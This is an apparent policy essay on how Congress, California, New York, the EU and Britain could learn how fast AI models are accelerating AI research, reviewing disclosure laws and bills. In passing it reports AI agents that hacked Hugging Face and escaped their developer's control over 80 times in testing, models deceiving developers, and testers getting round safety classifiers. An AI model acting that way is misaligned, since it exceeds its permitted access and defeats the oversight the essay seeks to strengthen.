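House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN in September that Congress was "obviously less qualified" than the developers to write rules for AI, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*. He wanted a partnership with the companies instead. The House's AI task force had conceded in 2024 that not all lawmakers are AI experts, though it urged "robust oversight" of the Pentagon's use of AI (The Washington Times, 2024).

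Johnson is surely right that few members could design a training run, but it is much easier to read an estimate of research speed and ask how the company measured it. Members already judge weapons and medicines without being engineers or doctors. Congress is also partly responsible for its own lack of expertise, because in 1995 it closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised it on science, to save money. It could hire technical staff again for a tiny fraction of what it spends on the agencies they would oversee.

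There is more reason to worry about partisanship since the elections. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, joked on election day about planting new forests to supply the paper for his party's subpoenas. A company could reasonably fear that a committee chairman would use its data in a fight with the president.

However, a president who alone has the figures can use them to help his party without outsiders seeing it. Interest in AI oversight also crosses party lines. A Republican opened the Hugging Face inquiry, and three Republicans and seven Democrats signed a House letter in September calling for stronger AI "oversight, security, and transparency". Giving both parties the same document on the same day would make selective use harder, because either could correct the other.

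### Briefings that silence legislators

A member of Congress who hears a figure in a classified briefing can no longer safely repeat it, even if she could have worked it out from newspapers. After 2001, officials briefed a few legislators on warrantless surveillance and then treated their silence as support. A company or agency that wants to avoid public debate might therefore prefer to brief its critics rather than ignore them.

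Closed meetings can shut down debate even when nothing is classified. In 2023 Schumer organised nine closed "AI Insight Forums", where technology executives met senators. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) notes that the Senate never released a comprehensive record of the forums. It argues that the secrecy helped to kill the bills that followed, because the press and the public had little idea why Congress needed to act. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from the negotiations. Both explanations may be true, and bills with open hearings also fail.

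The best remedy is to make secrecy the exception and record what remains secret. The GAO report is a useful model. Its detailed findings don't name the platforms, and it withholds the prompts and methods that beat the safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). The public still learned the result about a month after the GAO finished the report, and Hassan could talk about it freely. But the executive decides what to classify. Both chambers have rules for releasing classified information over a president's objection but have hardly ever used them, so a legislator can't count on them.

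### How many legislators, and what the public should learn

These objections bear on different decisions. Leaks and insider trading become more likely as more people know. How serious weak expertise and partisanship are depends on which legislators know and what help they have. The danger that secrecy will silence legislators is greatest when only a few of them know and the public doesn't.

Some arithmetic shows why numbers matter. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of everyone else. The chance that at least one of *n* people leaks it is 1 − 0.99ⁿ:

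- for eight legislators, about 8%;
- for a committee of 40, about 33%;
- for all 535 members of Congress, more than 99%.

The 1% figure is made up, and people differ in how discreet they are. But the whole of Congress should be told only facts that the country could tolerate being made public.

The same formula weakens the case against briefing a committee. If 300 employees of the company already know the secret, the chance of a leak is about 95% before any legislator is told. Telling 40 legislators raises that chance to about 97%. Secrecy is a much better reason not to brief a committee when only a handful of people in the company know.

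How much to disclose should therefore depend on the audience. The pace of research, with its margin of error, could go to every member of Congress and to the public. The evidence behind it could go to a committee with cleared technical staff, who could check it. The techniques that cause the acceleration could stay inside the company unless investigators need them.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues also wanted the government and the public to see more of automated AI research. They had doubts about deliberately slowing it down, and they warned against creating a regulatory apparatus that someone could misuse. Publishing a growth rate fits that caution, since it gives officials no new power over any company.

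Voters also have an interest in the figure, because they can't judge whether their representatives responded well to AI without knowing how fast it was advancing. In one exit poll in November, 56% said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

### A joint select committee on automated AI research

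*A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, published in late 2026 by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, proposed one way of settling who should know. It argued that the threat from automated AI research was serious and urgent enough for Congress to "act decisively". It has a narrower subject than most proposals for an AI committee, which would cover everything from data centres to chatbots for children.

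A joint select committee is a temporary body with members from both chambers. Congress can create one by a concurrent resolution, which the president doesn't sign and so can't veto. The resolution sets the committee's membership, powers and deadline, and its value depends heavily on these choices.

If seats were allocated in proportion to party strength, Democrats would hold about 12 of 20 in the new Congress and could issue subpoenas without Republican support. An even split would make the committee's findings more credible to a Republican president, but either party could block an inquiry. Members drawn from the intelligence, armed services, commerce and homeland security committees would bring useful knowledge and might reduce resistance from those committees, but they would also have several other jobs.

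To learn more than the companies volunteer, the committee would need cleared technical staff, authority to publish its findings, and subpoena power over companies and agencies. To advance legislation, it would need separate authority. The old atomic energy committee could send bills straight to the floor, but most select committees can only make recommendations to the standing committees, whose chairs may be unwilling to follow them.

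Setting the committee's deadline is hard because AI research will continue while it works. In 2011 Congress gave a joint select committee, with six members from each party, less than four months to agree on reducing the deficit, and it failed to reach a deal. A longer inquiry could fall behind the research unless the committee asked for monthly figures from the start and published them as they arrived.

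The prospects for a new congressional committee on AI are unpromising. As of October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January, had not ruled out a select panel, but Lau and colleagues noted a report that incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions. In the Senate, John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked both candidates for Democratic leader to create a select committee. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who supported a joint committee, lost the leadership race to Schumer on 1 December, and Schumer has not taken a position. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reported that two incoming chairmen, Ron Wyden and Sanders, would not commit themselves. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee until January, said that taking the issue away from existing committees "makes no sense".

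Cruz has a point, because a new committee would need months to hire staff and get their clearances, while existing committees already have both. Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico tried to meet this objection in September when he asked for a Senate select committee that would "complement, not displace" the others. That would make it easier to create, but perhaps also easier to ignore. Luján thought task forces and working groups could educate members but could not build lasting expertise, according to *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026).

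*A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) proposed a different body, a bipartisan commission with members from government and the private sector. Baird cited the commission that rethought American intelligence after the Cold War and the one that investigated the attacks of September 2001. Outside members could give the work more time and technical knowledge than legislators can. But the September 11 commission took about 20 months to report, and if AI progress doubled in speed, that period would bring 40 months of progress at the earlier pace. Baird wanted Congress to act without waiting for the commission, and would require embedded independent reviewers right away.

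Existing committees could also start long before the two chambers could agree on a joint committee. Hassan takes over the Senate Homeland Security Committee in January and has promised that one of its first hearings will be about AI. The chair can subpoena documents and witnesses without a committee vote, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Primer for Congress* (2025). If that rule survives the change of majority, she could demand the full METR report on Anthropic in her first week.

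## State and European laws that require reports on internal AI use

Congress has not required AI companies to report how they use their models internally, but California has. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill by its author, State Senator Scott Wiener. OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent company lobbied against SB 53 because they preferred uniform federal rules, while Anthropic supported it, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Newsom signs AI safety law opposed by Meta, Google, OpenAI* (2025).

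New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union has a code of practice for the most advanced models. These rules give officials some information about internal deployment, but legislators and the public get much less.

### What California asks for

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its strictest duties on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. President Biden's 2023 order used the same computing threshold. The revenue test probably excludes Safe Superintelligence, which has never released a model, however capable its undisclosed models become. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warned that a fixed computing threshold would also miss equally powerful newer models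 that need less computing to train.

Every three months, a large developer must send the governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. The company may choose another "reasonable schedule" if it tells the office in writing. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

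That list does not include the speed of research, so a company would have to mention acceleration only if its own assessment treated faster research as a cause of one of these disasters. The definition also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", so a summary need not cover what the NSA might lawfully do with a model.

A company that misses a filing or makes a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue to collect it. For a company at the $500 million revenue minimum, each penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue.

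### Where a filing goes

Suppose a company finishes a model in March and gives it only to its own researchers, who are working twice as fast by June. Its safety team considers whether the model could escape human control, judges the risk low, and mentions the faster research in its assessment. At the end of June the company submits a summary through a secure portal, which Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page describes as confidential.

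At Cal OES, only staff with a specific need to know may read the summaries. The act requires the office to review reports of safety incidents, but not these summaries. Reason Foundation feared that the filings could become a formality unless the office analysed and shared them.

Journalists cannot get the summary through the California Public Records Act, which exempts these filings. State legislators have little more access. Cal OES and the attorney general may forward incident reports and employees' complaints to the Legislature, the governor and the federal government, but the clause that allows this does not mention the internal-use summaries. A legislative committee could still demand one if its members suspected that it contained something important.

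From January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report that will contain anonymised, combined information about critical safety incidents but nothing from the summaries. The public can read the company's general safety framework, which must explain how it manages risks from internal use. The public can also read a report on each new model the company deploys, but the act defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a model used only inside the company needs no public report.

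Earlier versions of the bill would have made the internal-use assessments public, but amendments removed that requirement, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Legislators justified the confidentiality in the act itself, saying the filings could contain information that would threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. As with the NSA's secret benchmark, that reason hardly applies to figures on the pace of research.

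Even the yearly report may contain little. An event usually counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured or a catastrophe occurs, although a model that deceives its developer in a way that greatly raises the risk of catastrophe also qualifies. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports the state's view that the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face did not meet the threshold. The first yearly report could therefore omit the best-known AI incident of 2026.

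Californians learned more from a lawsuit that the state filed against OpenAI on 16 November, after an investigation that included a subpoena. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the company had admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had disclosed fewer cases publicly. It replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI company had found. The attorney general had a subpoena and a reason to publish, and the figure was in the newspapers within weeks. The confidential filings are not designed to make such information public.

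### What employees may report

An employee can also tell the state about an undisclosed model. SB 53 forbids companies to punish staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents ("covered employees") for reporting concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or poses a "specific and substantial danger" of catastrophe. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns and report those concerns to their directors every quarter.

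This protection would rarely help someone who wanted legislators to know about acceleration. The list of permitted recipients does not include legislators or journalists, and amendments made alongside those that made the risk assessments confidential dropped contractors from the protection. An older California law protects any employee who testifies about a suspected violation of the law in a public body's inquiry, but rapid research is not a violation. The attorney general will send the Legislature a yearly summary of employees' complaints, again without names.

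### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows California's rules on internal use. Companies must explain in their safety frameworks how they handle catastrophic risk from internal use, and must file confidential quarterly summaries (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*). The summaries go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which is also to publish a yearly report.

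Illinois went further in checking companies when it passed SB 315 in 2026, the first American law to require third-party safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Auditors can find evidence that a company would leave out of its own summary. But as under the White House accord, they don't have to measure the speed of research, and legislators learn the findings only if someone passes them on.

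Companies can voluntarily follow the EU's code to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. A company that follows it sends the AI Office, part of the European Commission, a report on each of its most advanced models before putting the model on the market. The report must describe how the company has used the model, including "its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". As written, this requirement addresses AI acceleration more directly than anything in SB 53, because companies must report whether they used the model to help build others.

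The weakness is that the report is due only when a model reaches the European market, so the company in the earlier example would not have to report anything to the AI Office in June. If it released the model in December, the office would learn only then what the model had been doing since March. The European Parliament receives no copy, though its members can question the Commission.

### Britain's voluntary tests

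Britain has no law that requires companies to report on their internal AI use. Its AI Security Institute, part of the science ministry, tests unreleased models with the companies' consent. Charnock and colleagues noted that Anthropic and OpenAI gave the institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, non-public versions of their safety classifiers. Testers found several ways round them, and the companies used the results to strengthen their safeguards. This access is valuable for security, but a company can provide it without revealing how much of its research is done by its models.

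Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, which has nine members from both houses, oversees Britain's three intelligence agencies, MI5, MI6 and GCHQ (the British equivalent of the NSA). Under the Justice and Security Act 2013 it can demand information from them, so it could ask GCHQ what AI companies had told it about their research. But a minister can refuse if the information is too sensitive, and the committee generally cannot examine operations that are still under way. Before publishing a report, the committee also shows it to the prime minister, who can have passages removed if they would harm the agencies' work.

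The AI Security Institute is not an intelligence agency, so any authority the committee has over it depends on a written agreement with the prime minister. The committee has complained that this agreement has not kept up as security work has spread to ordinary ministries. The committee also cannot compel a private company to hand over papers. The House of Commons committee that covers science can question the institute in public, but it does not normally see secret material. Both committees could easily miss a figure that a company gave the institute in confidence.

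| Place | Who receives the reports | Whether internal use counts | What legislators receive | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services | Yes, normally every three months | Yearly anonymised reports on incidents and employees' complaints | Safety frameworks and reports on deployed models |
| New York | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Yes, every three months | The office's yearly report | Safety frameworks and the yearly report |
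| European Union | The Commission's AI Office | In part, once a company brings the model to market | No regular report | Summaries of some company reports |
| Britain | AI Security Institute | Only if the company agrees | Whatever officials choose to share, and answers to committees | Findings the institute publishes |

### Whether these reports would reveal acceleration

None of these rules would reliably reveal acceleration, because none requires a company to state how fast its research is progressing. Charnock and colleagues found that neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies what a company should disclose about internal deployments. They proposed a list covering what the models can do, how the company uses them, its safety measures, and its internal rules.

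Several items would help an analyst detect a speed-up, including each internal model's scores on tests of programming and research engineering, which the company would report after every major update and at least every 90 days. These scores over time would show whether progress was getting faster, and METR's estimate for Anthropic relied partly on a similar index. But Charnock and colleagues acknowledged that the best models may soon score too high on these tests to be told apart.

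Other items are how long models work without human direction and what share of changes to the training system a human expert reviews. If that share fell from 90% to 30% in a year, AI would probably be doing more of the work, though the company might instead have become careless.

The list also includes the share of internal computing that goes to internally deployed models rather than public ones. If that share rises from 10% to 40% while the company's total internal computing doubles, the computing used by internally deployed models grows eightfold, but a regulator who sees only the share would think it had grown fourfold. Even the eightfold figure measures computing and not the speed of research, since a company can use much more computing without getting results proportionately faster.

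Charnock and colleagues chose four priorities for companies unwilling to report everything. Two concern safety measures and monitoring, and the others are how far internal models surpass public ones and how many training changes people review. A company that reported only these would not disclose how fast its AI development is moving. They chose the list to help outsiders judge safety, which is a reasonable aim but different from tracking pace.

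They also worried that if a company disclosed a sharp rise in computing for internal research, competitors might race harder. They proposed giving the most sensitive figures to regulators or to evaluators bound by confidentiality. In California, the best evidence of acceleration would then be in files that legislators do not receive. They also wanted a high-level public report, which would give legislators and the public some of the missing information if companies agreed to write one.

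A regulator also has to know whether the figures are true. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi et al. (2026) described SB 53 as a law under which companies design their own safety practices and the government checks their claims. They concluded that California still needs stronger means of evaluation and a response to recursive self-improvement.

### California's proposed changes

Newsom ordered a review in September, after the hacking incidents, and the state published it on 16 November as *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. One recommendation would require developers to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. These figures would reveal the eightfold rise in the example above. The requirement would come closer to a legal duty to report acceleration than any other state measure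 in force or under discussion. The published summaries do not specify whether the Legislature and the public would see the figures.

The report also recommended giving the state power to cap the use of AI to design its successors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Officials could hardly enforce a cap without measuring that use, so this power would give them a strong reason to collect the data.

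Independent auditors would give state regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. This matters because public versions can omit evidence, as when Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's public assessment. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. The panel suggested that state officials could assign evaluations to auditors so that companies would not choose their own. California will regulate who may audit AI companies under two laws signed in September, but it does not yet require any company to have an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

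The recommendations are not binding until the Legislature acts, and its members could not propose bills before 7 December. OpenAI had already asked in August for SB 53 to require monitoring of models in training. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* called this a surprising reversal. The request concerned models that might break into other companies' systems, not the speed of research.

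### Federal attempts to override the states

In 2025 a Republican budget bill would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years (Jackson, 2025, *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say*). Its sponsors argued that one national framework would be better than a patchwork of state laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Later that year President Trump signed an executive order aimed at blocking state AI safety laws, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. California's attorney general had opposed three federal attempts to block state AI laws, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

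An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress. Some federal bills under discussion would override state laws. The companies' argument for uniform rules has some merit, because a developer could otherwise face slightly different forms in every state. But overriding SB 53 with a weaker federal law, or without a replacement, would end the only regular filings on internal use that an American government now requires.

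SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If a classified contract barred a company from describing a model's work to outsiders, the company could argue that it had to leave that work out of its California summary. State officials without clearances could not read the contract to check this claim.

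## Designs for a law that notifies Congress

State officials without clearances cannot read a classified AI contract, but Congress can require the agency that signed it to report what it learned. Several federal laws already require the executive branch to notify congressional committees of secret matters. These laws deal with the government's own operations, and none mentions what a company tells an agency about its research.

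### The notice laws already in force

The broadest duty to notify Congress is in section 3091 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, *General congressional oversight provisions*. It requires the president to keep the two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant ones that an agency is still planning. The president does not need the committees' approval to go ahead with a planned activity. The president must also report illegal intelligence activities promptly.

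Section 3092 gives the director of national intelligence and the heads of agencies a matching duty. According to the text on LegalFix, a legal reference site, this duty covers activities that government bodies engage in themselves and activities that others carry out "for or on behalf of" them. An AI company that trains models for its own purposes is not acting on the NSA's behalf, so its research falls outside the duty, even if the NSA knows a lot about it.

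It is less clear whether the briefing counts as an intelligence activity. Executive Order 12333, which has governed the intelligence agencies since 1981, defines intelligence activities as everything the agencies may do under that order. Under that definition, an NSA officer who collects facts about AI research is carrying one out. But section 3091 does not fully define the term. PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §3091*, a plain-language summary, lists only two things that the term includes, covert actions and financial intelligence activities. An NSA lawyer could argue that the agency met the company to help protect American computer networks, which is not spying. Even if the lawyer was wrong, an official would still have to decide that the meeting was important enough to report, because agencies often meet companies and do not report every conversation.

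The position changes once the NSA uses the figure. If its analysts compare an American company's pace with intercepted evidence about a Chinese laboratory, the comparison is intelligence work on any reading. Section 3092 would require the agency to hand over the comparison if either committee asked.

Officials who wanted to stay silent could also cite the opening words of section 3092 of the U.S. Code, *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions* (2014), which require disclosure only so far as it is consistent with "due regard" for protecting sources, methods and "other exceptionally sensitive matters". A company's unreleased research could fit that last phrase. But according to PolicyRisk's summary of section 3091, nobody may refuse to give the committees information on the ground that sharing it would improperly disclose classified material. Together, the two provisions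 probably let an agency choose a careful way of telling the committees, but not withhold the information entirely.

Three narrower laws apply to particular kinds of secret operation:

- **Covert action (50 U.S.C. 3093).** The president must approve each covert action in a signed finding and report it to the intelligence committees. In extraordinary circumstances he may tell only the Gang of Eight. He must then give the other committee members a general description, and after 180 days either open the finding to them or explain why he will not. A finding must also state whether anyone outside the government will take a significant part.
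- **Special access programmes (10 U.S.C. 119).** The defence secretary sends the defence committees a yearly report on these programmes and may not start a new one until 30 days after notifying them. For the most sensitive, he may tell only each committee's chair and senior minority member.
- **Sensitive cyber operations (10 U.S.C. 395).** The defence secretary must notify the defence committees in writing within 48 hours of certain military hacking operations abroad.

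A voluntary briefing triggers none of these laws, because it is not an attempt to influence events abroad, does not create a programme, and does not involve hacking. Each law could apply later. If the CIA secretly used the company's model to influence a foreign election, the finding would have to mention the company's part if it was significant. But the notice would describe the operation, and a 48-hour report of a hack could be complete without saying which model wrote the code or how fast the company was developing new models.

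Intelligence agencies protect their most sensitive material in controlled access programmes, which resemble the Pentagon's special access programmes, and they have to notify Congress before they set one up. The U.S. Code's *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions* records that Congress added to these rules in December 2024. If the NSA created a new compartment to hold a company's figures, some legislators would learn that the compartment existed. But officials can usually file a company briefing under an existing classification, so they would rarely need a new compartment.

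The smallest change would be to amend the definition of "intelligence activities". Congress added financial intelligence activities to that definition with a few words, and it could do the same for information that an AI developer gives an intelligence agency about the pace of its research. The amendment would create no new office and would use committees that already have secure rooms and cleared staff. However, it would not require notice if a company told the intelligence agencies nothing.

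### Moran's bill

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in June, comes closest of any federal bill to requiring reports of AI-driven acceleration. Moran described it as an early-warning mechanism, according to a Reuters report relayed by PYMNTS. The commerce secretary would have 180 days to decide which models and developers it covers. Covered developers would then have to report certain events to the Commerce Department within seven days of learning about them.

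Most of the events involve misbehaviour, theft or dangerous abilities, but one is evidence that a model, "when unprompted, has demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" AI research. The developer must also know or reasonably believe that the development could have serious implications for national security or public safety.

The word "unprompted" could defeat the purpose. At Anthropic and OpenAI, people still set the priorities and assign tasks to the models. A company that had doubled its research pace by giving thousands of agents good instructions could argue that no model had accelerated anything unprompted. Moran may have wanted to exclude abilities that appear only when testers look for them. That makes sense for deception or hacking, but for research speed it excludes the ordinary case, which deleting two words would fix.

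The secretary must inform Congress within 48 hours if a report presents an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. The deadline for other reports is 30 days, but it is unclear which reports this covers. The bill applies it to "any report submitted under paragraph (2)", and more than one paragraph has that number. Paragraph (2) of the subsection on timing deals only with supplementary reports, while paragraph (2) of the preceding subsection lists the reportable events. If the deadline covers only supplementary reports, Congress might never hear of an acceleration report that presented no imminent or ongoing risk and needed no supplement.

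Ten people would receive the notice: the Speaker, the House minority leader, the two Senate party leaders, and the chairs of six committees, including both intelligence committees. The bill leaves out the committees' senior minority members. A party that controls both chambers, as Democrats will from January, would therefore hold eight of the ten places, leaving two for Moran's fellow Republicans. The Gang of Eight, by contrast, has four members from each party.

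The bill protects companies that report. Outsiders could not obtain a report under freedom-of-information laws, and governments could not use it to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action, except to respond to a danger or enforce the reporting duty. A company has less reason to hide bad news if the government cannot use its report as evidence against it. The same clause could make it awkward for a regulator to cite the reports when writing rules about automated research.

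The bill had only one sponsor when it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 25 June, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026).

### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is much longer and has more support. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it with Lori Trahan on 23 July, and two more members from each party joined them, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security.

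Much of it follows California's SB 53. Large developers would send the under secretary a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any catastrophic risks from internal use. They would report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. The definition of catastrophic risk is nearly the same as California's, so it has the same gap for acceleration.

The bill improves on SB 53 in some respects. The under secretary must review every summary, while California requires its officials to review only incident reports. A company counts as a large developer if it has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and has at least $50 million in revenue, so the bill would cover companies that spend heavily and sell little. It would not cover a company with no revenue, however much research its models did.

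From 2028, the under secretary would send Congress a yearly report with combined, anonymous information about safety incidents. The report would include nothing from the summaries on internal use, although state attorneys general could opt in to receive those summaries.

Another clause would write a form of executive-only disclosure into law. Developers would normally have to publish a report on each new model they deploy. But a developer that supplies a model under confidentiality terms for security reasons, for example to an agency that uses it in secret, could send the report to the under secretary and delay publication until it deploys the model without such terms. The delay is reasonable, but nothing would require the under secretary to show the report to a committee in the meantime.

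The bill lets the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Within three days, he must send the order and his reasons, in unclassified form as far as practicable, to the commerce and judiciary committees of both chambers. The bill does not require him to send them to the intelligence committees. This requirement would not apply if he learned of a sharp acceleration but did not issue an order.

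Outside assessors have the best chance of catching acceleration. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed verifier to assess their safety measures at least every six months. The assessment would have to cover internal use. If new information, including new model abilities, undermined a favourable finding, the verifier would have to report it within seven days. A verifier who had approved a company's safeguards in January could reasonably decide by June that they were too slow for research moving at twice the speed. But the law would not require the verifier to measure the speed of research, and the company could redact trade secrets before publishing the findings.

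The bill would also bar states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Lawyers could argue about whether "new" spares existing laws. If it does not, the federal summaries would replace California's, and the clause would stop the state from adopting the computing disclosures that its November review recommended.

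Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which attacked the secrecy of the White House framework in August, had already assessed the bill in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). The prior proposal was a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It included whistleblower protections, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, but the bill that Obernolte introduced has none. Trahan has since been working on requirements for recursive self-improvement. Any bill that has not passed lapses when the present Congress ends in January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it and can revise it then.

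### The defence bill and adversaries' progress

Congress passes a defence authorisation bill nearly every year, so members often use it to add reporting requirements. In June Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, proposed an amendment to the 2027 bill. The *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would set up a Pentagon team to monitor how fast China and other adversaries are approaching artificial general intelligence. The armed services committees would receive a first report within 180 days and then one every year, with a classified annex on Chinese military AI.

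The amendment doesn't require a report on how fast American companies are advancing AI. A committee could learn that a Chinese laboratory had sped up by half and have no official figure for American companies to compare it with. The Pentagon could include one, since each report must cover the national security implications of advanced AI, and the amendment requires officials to review companies' safety frameworks and to define levels of AI by, among other things, its ability to produce more powerful AI. Requiring the same estimate for the leading American developers would make the amendment a notice law.

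Two of the amendment's other provisions could lead to more secrecy. One would have the Pentagon study running its own centralised, highly secure project to build artificial general intelligence, including the project's chain of command. The other would have it consider borrowing from the restricted-data rules for atomic weapons, which make information secret automatically. If Congress applied automatic secrecy to AI research, a company could break the law by publishing figures like those OpenAI and Anthropic released in 2026.

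A duty on the NSA to notify Congress fits more naturally in the intelligence authorisation bill, because the intelligence committees write that bill. They could use it to amend section 3092, or to withhold part of an agency's budget until a report arrives.

### Why IFP would leave the pace of research to voluntary disclosure

IFP wants far more public information about automated research than any of these bills would produce. Its list includes the gap between a company's internal and public models, changes in the number of human researchers, the share of tasks that people review, and the computing power used for experiments designed by AI rather than by people. It also wants companies to break down how quickly their models are improving and why.

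But IFP does not want the law to require these figures. It wants Congress to protect whistleblowers and to require companies to disclose their risk management, safety incidents and the documents that describe how a model should behave. Companies would publish the figures on pace voluntarily, encouraged by their staff and industry bodies. This fits IFP's wish to avoid creating a regulator that someone could misuse. A legal definition of research speed could also go out of date within a year.

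IFP's own history of the subject gives reason to doubt that voluntary disclosure would last. In 2020 OpenAI published the design and training recipe of GPT-3, and in 2022 Google published detailed findings on how performance grows with computing power and data. The companies stopped sharing such details as the stakes rose. Competition would probably end voluntary disclosure again when a company had the most to hide. As a compromise, a law could require companies to report a few numbers and leave the rest of IFP's list voluntary.

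### Choices for whoever drafts the law

A law could require notice to Congress once AI research reaches a set speed, such as twice its earlier pace. This threshold is simple but open to dispute when estimates fall close to it. Anthropic's private estimate in August was just under two, so a rule based only on the central estimate would not have required notice. A rule that applied whenever the plausible range included two would have required notice then, and also for METR's later range of 1.3 to 3.

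The baseline matters as much. Suppose a company's pace is 1 in 2024, 1.5 in early 2026 and 2 at the end of 2026. Its pace has doubled since 2024 but risen by a third since early 2026 (2 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 1.33). The law should fix the baseline period, or companies will choose the one that shows the smallest increase.

Regular reports avoid both problems because a company has to give its figure whatever it is. They also remove the temptation to postpone a calculation that might show that the company has crossed a threshold.

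The law could require the agency, the company, or both to notify Congress. An agency already has procedures for this, but it may not want to embarrass a company whose model it needs. A company knows its own figures best but has reasons to understate them. Requiring both to report would let a committee compare the two accounts. Private parties already file directly with Congress. Since 1995, for example, lobbyists have had to register with the clerk of the House and the secretary of the Senate.

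The intelligence committees can store secrets and oversee the NSA, but they have little experience regulating companies, and their members cannot discuss much of what they hear. The commerce committees have more regulatory experience and can speak more freely, but they are less equipped to store secrets or oversee the NSA. Sending the report to both would cover intelligence and regulation, provided that each party's senior members receive it on the same day. The former Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had members from both parties and a statutory right to information, and Congress could give a new AI committee the same right.

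Delay does more harm when research is fast, so a yearly report to Congress would come far too late. A week is enough time for a company to write down a number and explain how it got it.

The eight-member briefings after 2001 showed that information is of little use to members of Congress who cannot share it with anyone who understands it. Moran's bill names ten recipients but doesn't mention their staff. The law could let each recipient designate a cleared technical adviser and require the sender to answer the adviser's questions.

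Existing law offers a good template for the notice. Under the rule in FindLaw's *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions*, notices of significant planned activities and failures must be in writing and include the relevant facts and an explanation of their significance. For AI research, the facts would include the estimated speed-up, its range and the method used to estimate it. The explanation would have to come from someone able to say what the speed-up meant for the security of the AI model and the time left to prepare.

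The law could require an unclassified summary, with a classified annex where necessary, as the FRONTIER Act does for emergency orders. It should also state that a company's own figures do not become secret because the company has shared them with an agency. Otherwise, a company could brief the NSA first and then tell a committee, perhaps sincerely, that it was no longer free to discuss them.

**Trade secrets.** The law could let companies keep their techniques on their own premises for cleared staff to inspect, and could punish staff who disclosed them. Under Moran's bill, a company does not give up trade secret protection by reporting, and the law could copy that clause unchanged.

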